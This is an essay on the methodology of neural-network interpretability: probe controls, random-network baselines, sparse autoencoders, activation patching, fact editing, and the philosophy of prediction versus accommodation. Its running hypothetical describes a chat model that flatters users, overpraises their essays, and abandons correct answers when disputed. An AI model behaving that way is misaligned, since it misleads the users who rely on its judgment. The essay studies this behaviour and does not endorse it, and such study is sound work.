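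Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes. Researchers have also adapted them to rule out a specific property of the inputs as the explanation for a probe's success. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an internal state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The control probes could still use position, but no other information that predicted the real labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average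 of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The deference group could do the same with the word "I", by shuffling its labels only among prompts that contain equally many first-person statements.

### Dead salmon, and networks that have learned nothing

Unlike control tasks, which change the labels, another kind of null control keeps the labels and replaces the model with something that cannot contain the mechanism. The best-known example is a neuroscience study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Discover Magazine reported that the analysis found several active voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) clustered in the salmon's brain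 cavity.

The statistical error was that researchers often tested each of the roughly 130,000 voxels in a typical scan without correcting for the number of tests. If every voxel contains only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 130 will pass. Researchers can avoid this by using a stricter threshold when they run more tests.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, repeated the demonstration on BERT, a widely studied language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the randomized network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

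A stricter threshold removes the weak correlations, but it does not remove the probe's success, which has a different cause. A random network still turns each word into a consistent set of numbers, so "terrible" leaves a recognisable trace in its activations. The probe learns which traces go with bad reviews. To separate what a model has learned from what was already in its input, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *k* of *B* copies score at least as well as the trained model, then

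p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

They applied the test with 100 copies to three well-known findings. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third test used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Others had taken this result as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and the last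 few did clearly better than the random layers.

So the comparison with random networks, which measures what training added, shows that training did add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Méloux and colleagues also warn against dismissing a layer that only matches the random networks, because it still contains the information and the model may still use it.

### Autoencoders on random networks

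Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model read the passages that activated the feature most strongly and wrote a label. It then used the label to predict whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. If its predictions were accurate, the feature counted as interpretable.

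Features from trained and random networks got similar scores, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a version where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, which removed all information about the word's identity.

Labels for features in random networks could sound more abstract than the features were. One feature was described as responding to adjectives of size and to things described by their size, but the listed examples that activated it most strongly all had the word "small". A feature that responds to one word is easy to label, and the label is easy to check, which helps explain the scores. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models this number tended to grow in later layers, and some features responded to many words with a consistent meaning, while in random networks the number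 stayed close to one.

Several interpretability researchers replied that the result was valid but partly due to the labelling procedure, according to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* Heap and colleagues would mostly agree. They say that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones, and that the average score does not show this.

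Not every method finds features in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way of reading concepts from a model's raw dimensions without an autoencoder. The same search recovered none of 175 features in randomly initialised versions of two models, and 11 in a third. Readers learn far more when a group reports such a number along with its successes.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They either froze part of the autoencoder at random values or let its directions move only a little from a random start. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting chosen concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The main autoencoders had 73,728 features each, so many that some will match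 almost any concept by chance.

The mildest restriction did best at reconstruction and editing, but its features were not purely random. It only required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which left up to 36% of the direction's squared length free to change. Versions with completely frozen directions edited facts less well, scoring roughly 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

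They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four reconstructed the data about equally well.

### A microprocessor as a test of the methods

Neuroscientists can rarely check their methods against a system that is already understood, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied those methods to a chip. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip fetches instructions, decodes them and does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording could record the activity of any of its 3,510 transistors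 or remove any of them.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Groups with recognisable roles, such as storing a value | How the groups work together |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specialised for a game; they do simple jobs such as addition |
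| Comparing each transistor with screen brightness | A few that tracked brightness closely | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | Some true influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator | In Pitfall, the accumulator's effect on the registers |
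| Reducing all the activity to six components | The clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses them to process information |

The last row is the most relevant to one-mechanism claims because the method found something real. The clock runs during all three games, and none of them would work without it. Calling it the common cause of the games would be right in a sense, but wouldn't explain how any of them works. Similarly, the three deference findings could share a direction that is active whenever a chat model answers a person, without that direction explaining any of them.

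Interpretability researchers can reply that they are much better placed than neuroscientists. Méloux and colleagues make this point despite their criticisms, noting that researchers have complete access to an artificial network, can intervene anywhere in it and can build null versions of it. A neuroscientist cannot obtain a monkey brain with the same cells but random connections. Many of these controls also take little compute, since randomising a network's weights requires no new training.

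Jonas and Kording also had complete access, and it did not make the methods work. But they were deliberately testing naive uses of those methods, on three complicated games. They thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation. They couldn't yet run programs written for that purpose, whereas anyone with a language model can write a thousand prompts that differ in a single respect. I think the reply is right about what researchers can do, but it doesn't excuse a paper that didn't do it.

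### What a study needs before it claims a shared representation

The most direct test is to train a probe on one behaviour and apply it unchanged to another. If the deference group trains three probes separately and all three work, it has shown only that each situation can be read from the model's internal activity. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests transfer between kinds of grammatical error. The researchers trained probes on one kind, such as the misuse of words like "ever", and tested them on another, such as errors of verb agreement. They required these probes to beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. They chose this margin after finding that probes applied too early in the sentence scored within about 3 points of the shuffled ones.

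The probe also has to predict behaviour, not just recognise the situation. In the earlier example, the model gives up a correct answer in 40 of every 100 disputes. The direction should be more active in those 40 than in the other 60, when the users' messages are otherwise similar. If it is equally active in all 100, it may represent the dispute, but it can't explain why the model gives way in some disputes and not others. A probe trained to separate the 40 from the 60 should also predict, without retraining, which essays receive inflated praise.

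Even successful transfer could result from the prompts' wording, so the group needs prompts that separate deference from other likely explanations, such as first-person statements, emotional language and length. It also needs ordinary conversations in which the direction should show little activity, to rule out a signal that is present whatever the model is doing, like the chip's clock.

The group should also report how many directions it tried and confirm the chosen one on prompts not used to choose or name it. It should run the whole procedure on at least 20 randomised copies of the model, keeping the trained embeddings in some of them to see how much of the result comes from the embeddings alone. If the direction is an autoencoder feature, the group should also retrain the autoencoder from different random starts, because the features it finds can depend on the start. *Unstable Features,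 Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines this problem.

If a study passes these tests, researchers can reasonably say that the three behaviours share a representation. The same tests apply to features that researchers interpret as personas, and to "lens" methods that translate activations into words. To say that the representation produces the behaviours, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviours change too.

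## Evidence from changing a model's internal activity

Suppose the deference group now ablates its direction, and the model gives way less often, praises authors less and hedges more with confident users. The direction evidently influences all three behaviours, but it may not be the single mechanism behind them. The ablation may have made the model worse at everything. The direction may carry an input that three separate mechanisms use. Or the ablation may have put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, where parts that normally do nothing affect its behaviour.

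### Selective effects and general damage

In a made-up experiment on another chat model, the group measures the three behaviours and arithmetic, an unrelated ability, before and after ablating the direction. The table shows the drop in each, in percentage points, for two possible outcomes.

| Measure | Rate before | Fall if the effect is selective | Fall if the damage is general |
|---|---|---|---|
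| A: gives up a correct answer in a dispute | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| B: overpraises an essay that the user claims | 90% | 38 | 38 |
| C: drops its hedges for a confident user | 60% | 3 | 35 |
| D: solves an arithmetic problem | 80% | 2 | 36 |

If the effect is selective, A and B may share a mechanism that C does not, and the group should claim that the mechanism explains two behaviours instead of three. If all four rates fall by similar amounts, the group has probably just damaged the model. If it had measured only A, B and C, it would have seen falls of 40, 38 and 35 points and might have claimed that one mechanism explains all three.

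Arithmetic is a fair comparison only if it is about as easy to disrupt as the other behaviours. A damaged model might still solve very easy problems while losing subtler behaviours, so the comparison needs several unrelated tasks of varying difficulty.

The group should also measure how far the ablation moves the activations, and then move them equally far in random directions. Ablating a random direction is usually too small a change for this comparison, because in a space of 4,000 dimensions such a direction carries on average only 1/4,000 of the activations' squared length. If the random changes lower A by 2 points, about 38 of the 40 points depend on the particular direction. If they lower A by 35, almost any disturbance of that size would have had a similar effect. If the random changes do little but the ablation lowers every score, the direction matters for whatever the model is doing,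 like the clock in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied.

Two rates can fall by a similar number of percentage points but by different proportions. In the selective case, A drops from 50% to 10%, leaving a fifth of it, while B drops from 90% to 52%, leaving 58%. Most of the overpraising must then come from somewhere else, unless other parts of the model compensated for the ablation, as in the Hydra effect.

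Even if ablating a direction selectively weakens A and B, they may not share a mechanism, because later parts of the model may use that direction for different purposes. The group can check this by intervening at later layers. If removing one later component lowers only A, and removing another lowers only B, the two behaviours share an input but have at least partly separate mechanisms. The shared input would still be useful for a developer to know about, but it is a smaller discovery than the paper's claim.

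### A patch that opens an unused route

An intervention can also produce a behaviour by a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. When the input is *x*, the hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the network computes

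output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output therefore equals the input, and only the third unit contributes to it. The first unit copies the input, but nothing uses the copy. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, and patches from the second run into the first along a direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. This changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), a state that never occurs without the patch. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. Neither of the first two units ordinarily contributes to the output, yet the result makes it look as if the network keeps its input along this direction. The output changed because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch carried part of that difference into the second unit, where a change affects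 the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given text like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

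Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for a direction in this MLP that would make the model score the wrong name above the correct one when they patched it from a text with the names in the opposite order. They ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead in score each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

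| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that can't affect the rest of the model. It can be large in an MLP, because the MLP's last step compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least three-quarters of the dimensions disconnected. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three of the later heads don't use. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found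 a direction with an even stronger effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects are ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units, not illusions. They applied the first check to the third unit of the tiny network, which alone carries the input to the output. Without its disconnected part, this direction kept only 20% of its effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length one. Rescaled to length one, it has its full effect, but so does what remains of the misleading direction. Either way, the check fails to pick out the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial there, because describing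 the hidden units differently makes the two directions swap roles.

The dispute therefore depends on results from real models. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, around 85% in one. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer.

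Patching the whole MLP gives better evidence than either argument. If the MLP normally passed on the order of the names, replacing all its activity should have pushed the model towards the wrong name, and it did not. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. But Makelov and colleagues' results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair, which they find implausible. The deference group can run the same check with little extra work. If patching its direction from a dispute into an essay prompt increases the praise, patching the whole layer should normally increase it too.

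### Changing a fact where the model does not store it

Researchers often confirm that they have found the source of a behaviour by changing that part of the model and seeing the behaviour change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

They used causal tracing, a form of patching, to locate each fact. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer completed it with "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. The layers that restored the most presumably carry the fact. Separately, they used ROME, an editing method that alters the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a false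 answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

ROME's developers chose layer 6 because tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early and middle layers. Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, but edits also scored above 96% at every other layer that Hase and colleagues tested, except the last. For individual facts, the tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13).

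Hase and colleagues then tried to make the two methods agree. They erased facts instead of replacing them, strengthened facts the model already knew, used the same noisy inputs for editing as for tracing, and tried other editing methods. The tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues explain more specifically that such an edit can work like their misleading patch, by activating a pathway through an MLP that the model doesn't ordinarily use. They tested this in a larger version of GPT-2 by approximating ROME edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the edits almost completely stopped working.

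Hase and colleagues studied only short factual sentences and two fairly small models, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. In their view, tracing shows where information travels in an unaltered model, and editing shows where a researcher can change the answer. The same distinction applies to steering, which can produce a behaviour by changing a part of the model where that behaviour does not ordinarily arise.

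### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A group could respond by requiring every intervention to change the model's output exactly as the explanation predicts. Before the dead-salmon study, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how many explanations would meet this standard. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and check each one.

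They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can perform the task on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted the units' activity. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers yes if the first check passes and the second fails. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers yes if either check passes. For each algorithm, they looked for units whose activity could represent the intermediate steps, patched that activity from one run into another, and compared the output with what the algorithm predicted.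 They found 159 assignments of steps to units for which the output always matched the prediction, including some for each algorithm.

Some of the explanations counted here share an algorithm and differ only in which units implement it, which is a mild disagreement. But the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and which one the network uses could not be determined from perfect scores on the test.

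As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for one-mechanism claims because it suggests that having to account for more behaviours can rule out some explanations, though many still remained.

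All these networks are much smaller than a language model. Méloux and colleagues also examined a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only its last few layers. They accept that the problem may shrink in large language models, but say that anyone who believes this needs to show it. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that works, and Méloux and colleagues think the argument between Makelov's group and Wu's is largely about what an explanation should be for. A claim that one mechanism produces three behaviours is about how the model actually works, so it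 matters whether other explanations fit the same evidence.

### One task with a shared mechanism, one meaning with several

Two studies from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about language models. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked why a model's accuracy depends so much on how a user phrases a request. One model's accuracy at giving the opposites of the same words varied by a factor of four between prompts. They compared prompts that use instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that use examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:") across 13 models and 17 simple tasks.

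The researchers looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task rather than the answer. For a task about capital cities, one such head gives "cities", and for a task about opposites, another gives "opposite". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of these heads on average. A head counted if one of its ten strongest words fitted the task in at least 10% of prompts, which is a lenient criterion. But unrelated tasks often used different heads, so the lenient criterion alone doesn't explain the overlap.

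Yang and colleagues tested whether the shared heads do the same job for instructions and examples. They recorded the heads' average activity during each and patched it into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly. Activity from either source improved accuracy by a similar amount. As a control, they patched the same heads with activity from a related task, naming a country's currency, and this did not have the same effect. This control is stricter than a random direction because it puts realistic activity into the same heads and changes only the task.

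The patches recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so Yang and colleagues describe the heads as part of the mechanism. Earlier researchers had also found that the heads that produce function vectors are mostly different for instructions and examples. The strength of the intervention also mattered. When Yang and colleagues moderately amplified the heads associated with the Python programming language, a model that was writing JavaScript switched to Python 90% of the time. When they amplified the heads too much, the model repeated the word "Python". A researcher who checked only whether the output mentioned Python would have missed this failure.

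Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, compared different answers to the same prompt. They collected 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. For each answer, they recorded its meaning and an internal profile, which measured how much each of many internal features, active while the model processed the question, had pushed the model towards the words of that answer. Sorting the answers by meaning did not also sort them by internal process. Some answers that meant nearly the same had very different profiles, and some with different meanings had similar ones.

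Part of this difference may come from the method. Cho and colleagues calculated each profile from the exact words of the answer, so two paraphrases could have different profiles only because their wording differs. The profiles are also estimates, based on a simplified substitute for the model's MLPs. But Cho and colleagues followed up with steering experiments, which they regard as causal evidence that the groups reflect something real in the model.

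The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues found a shared but partial mechanism across different requests for the same one-word answer. Cho and colleagues compared different answers to one request, and found that similar meaning is not a reliable sign of similar mechanism. Their result should worry the deference group, which grouped its three oddities because they all look like deference. The group could adapt Yang and colleagues' experiment to test this grouping. It would patch the activity along its direction from disputes into essay prompts, and compare the effect with that of patching in activity from a related situation, such as a user who is angry but disputes nothing.

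### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often have good evidence for one claim but state a stronger one. They use a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about which things occur together, what happens when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The table applies these distinctions to a model that refuses harmful requests.

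| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Refusal can be read from this layer | A probe that predicts refusal |
| Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses | An intervention, compared with the unaltered model |
| The model would have refused this particular prompt if the layer's activity had been different | An intervention on that prompt, and an account of what stays fixed when the activity changes |
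| This is the only mechanism of refusal | Tests that rule out other routes |
| The effect also holds for new kinds of prompt | Tests on such prompts, or good reasons to expect the effect to carry over |

A probe can't show that changing a layer would change whether the model refuses, because something earlier in the model might produce both the layer's activity and the refusal. An intervention on the layer can test this directly, but it doesn't show whether other routes would have the same effect. Steering is also not enough to show that the model itself uses a particular direction to represent, for example, honesty. Joshi and colleagues ask for further evidence of this, such as effects that are specific to honesty and carry over to new situations.

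Standards of evidence may be too strict about particular cases. A researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, which shows directly what the model would have done with the other value. A doctor can't make the same comparison, because a patient can't take both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. It is harder to know what the activation represents and whether the model could reach the new value by itself.

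By these standards, with the selective result in the ablation table, the deference group could write that removing the direction reduces giving way and overpraising on the prompts it tested. To write that the model has "a deference mechanism", the group would also need to show that the two behaviours don't separate at later layers and that the direction works in ordinary use.

Joshi and colleagues also checked how often papers overstate their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had language models classify the wording of each claim and the method behind it. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest more than the method can establish. Typical examples were claims that a model "encodes" something, based on a probe, and claims to have found "the circuit" for a task, based on a patching experiment.

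This figure is rough. Seven language models' judgments of the wording agreed only moderately, and the share drops to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" count as convention. The audit also did not account for qualifications elsewhere in a paper. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as an error rate, because many researchers use "encodes" loosely and their experiments may be sound.

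## Explaining known findings and predicting new ones

The deference group fitted its claim to oddities it already knew about, and careful wording doesn't change that. If its first direction had explained only two of the three, the group could have tried another. Now suppose the group uses the direction to predict that the model will stop correcting a user's spelling once the user claims to be a teacher, and this fourth oddity turns out to be real. Most people would find this more impressive than any of the first three results, but philosophers disagree about whether they should.

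According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), predictivism is usually the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. Patrick Maher, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), lists Leibniz, Whewell and Popper among its supporters, and Mill and Keynes among its opponents. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", because the logical relation between a hypothesis and the evidence is the same whichever came first. Myrvold's formula likewise uses probabilities and has no term for which came first.

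Maher defended the value of prediction with an example about coin tosses. One person sees the results of 99 tosses and then writes down a sequence of 100 that matches them. Another person writes down the whole sequence in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, even if both wrote the same sequence, because the second person evidently has some way of predicting the coin.

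In *State of the field* (2013), Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus discuss a scientist who builds a theory to fit existing data and then pretends to have predicted the data. This looks like fraud, plausibly because the scientist is claiming more support for the theory than fitting known data provides.

### An old fact that counted

The standard counterexample to the importance of timing is Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves round the Sun, and in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that it moved faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers later put the excess at about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In November 1915, Einstein calculated that general relativity adds the following angle, in radians, to each orbit:

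6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. Scientists already had values for all of these, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century.

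The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit had been known for more than 50 years when general relativity explained it, yet physicists treated the result as strong evidence for the theory. They would have been much less impressed by Asaph Hall's 1894 proposal, which changed the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016. This also accounts for Mercury's orbit, but only because Hall chose the exponent to fit it. Later calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out.

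John Worrall has long argued that the difference lies in how the theorist used the fact. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher's account reveals no scientifically significant way in which it does. A fact is "use-novel" if nobody used it to build the theory, even if it was already known. Mercury's excess was use-novel for general relativity but not for Hall's law.

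Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz explain in *Novel Predictions* that Worrall separates general theories, which have adjustable numbers, from specific versions, in which those numbers are fixed. If gravity follows some power law, Mercury's orbit shows which exponent the law needs, but it can't also show that gravity follows a power law with that unusual exponent. That would require an independent fact that the specific version predicts, such as the Moon's motion. Similarly, if one direction explains the three oddities, the deference group can use them to help find it but can't count them again as evidence that such a direction exists.

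"Used" is not perfectly clear either. An earlier version of Einstein's theory gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and he later listed this among his reasons for abandoning it. Mercury's orbit therefore influenced his choice of theory, even though he did not adjust any number in the theory to fit it.

Accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that researchers are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data they accommodated than data they predicted. A group that has publicly predicted the spelling result has a motive to score borderline answers in its favour, so someone who doesn't know the prediction should do the scoring.

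### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the appeal of prediction in terms of overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measurements, errors included, and will often miss the eleventh badly. They suggest that accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already known, is a fault only when the method does nothing to guard against overfitting. A statistician who penalises each extra adjustable number can safely fit all the data at once. But readers often can't tell how much a theory was adjusted to fit the data, and a successful prediction is indirect evidence that the theory was not overfitted.

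The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses a different standard, the severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and the fit would probably have been much worse if the hypothesis were false. A hypothesis can pass even if someone derived it from the same data. For example, a teacher who calculates from the students' scores that the class average is 71 has used all the scores to form the hypothesis, but the calculation would be very unlikely to give 71 if the average were something else.

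Worrall gives two examples of explanations that were never at risk of being refuted. Fresnel's wave theory of light predicted a white spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. Physicists who thought light consists of particles later suggested they could explain the spot by making suitable assumptions about "diffracting forces". Creationists account for fossils by supposing that God chose to draw pretty pictures in the rocks. With enough freedom to choose the forces or God's intentions, either group could have explained the opposite observation just as easily.

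By Mayo's standard, the deference paper's three known oddities could still be good evidence if repeating the same search, including every choice, rarely finds a direction that fits three unrelated behaviours.

### The garden of forking paths

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known) for presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if the researchers had held it all along. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken later described a subtler problem, which they named "the garden of forking paths". Honest researchers who run a single analysis can still mislead themselves if they would have run a different one on different data.

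An interpretability study offers many places to choose:

- **Layer:** The group may use layer 18 because the direction looks clearest there.
- **Feature:** An autoencoder may offer tens of thousands of directions, and several may be active in all three situations.
- **Label:** "Deference", "politeness" and "avoiding conflict" would each fit a slightly different set of behaviours.
- **Threshold:** The group has to decide how active the direction must be to count as present, and how large a change in behaviour counts as an effect.
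- **Past findings:** Researchers have described dozens of odd behaviours in chat models, and the group decides which ones its mechanism should explain.

A model with 32 layers, 20 candidate directions in each and three possible thresholds gives 1,920 combinations before anyone chooses a label. Many of them would give nearly the same result, so the number of independent chances is much smaller. But if a combination with no real connection to the three behaviours fits them all 6% of the time, the probability that at least one combination fits is 46% with ten independent combinations and 95% with 50.

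The label is especially flexible because the group can decide what counts as deferential after seeing the result. The model hedges less with confident users, which sounds deferential. If it had hedged more, the group could have called that deferential too, since a deferential speaker avoids contradicting anyone outright.

### Eight findings out of twenty

Suppose an explanation is so loose that it has a 0.4 probability of fitting any given finding, whether or not the proposed mechanism exists. If researchers compare it with 20 known findings, it will fit eight on average. If it does fit eight and they publish only those, the paper looks strong. A reader who assumes they checked no others will put the probability of eight chance fits at 0.4⁸, or about 1 in 1,500. With 20 findings checked, the probability of at least eight chance fits is 58%.

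Now the researchers fix the layer, direction, label and thresholds, and write down what the explanation implies for ten new findings. The loose explanation still fits each with a probability of 0.4, so the probability that it fits nine or more is

10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0017

or about 1 in 600. An explanation that is right nine times in ten would reach nine or more with a probability of 0.74. Success therefore favours the accurate explanation over the loose one by a factor of about 440. Failure is less informative, because even the accurate explanation fails this test about a quarter of the time.

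The calculation assumes that the ten findings are independent. If five of them are versions of the same experiment on flattery, they count as little more than one finding. The calculation also depends on the figure of 0.4, which researchers rarely know. They could estimate it by mixing real findings with invented opposites, such as "the model praises essays less when the user claims to have written them", and asking colleagues who know the explanation but not the results to pick out the real ones. If the colleagues do no better than chance, the explanation rules out almost nothing.

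Predictions can also be tested against old results, as Einstein's theory was against Mercury's orbit, if nobody in the group had used those results or knew how they came out. In practice this is hard to establish because researchers read one another's papers, so new experiments are easier to trust.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar inputs

Lee and colleagues, who used the example of the translated doctor, argue that people can act on an interpretation only if it predicts what a model will do in new conditions. They also hope such predictions will reveal failures that existing tests miss.

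Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a mechanism found on ordinary prompts can predict which unusual prompts a model will get wrong. They used five tasks, and the model was mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier researchers had found that a model solves it by comparing the price with each limit and combining the answers.

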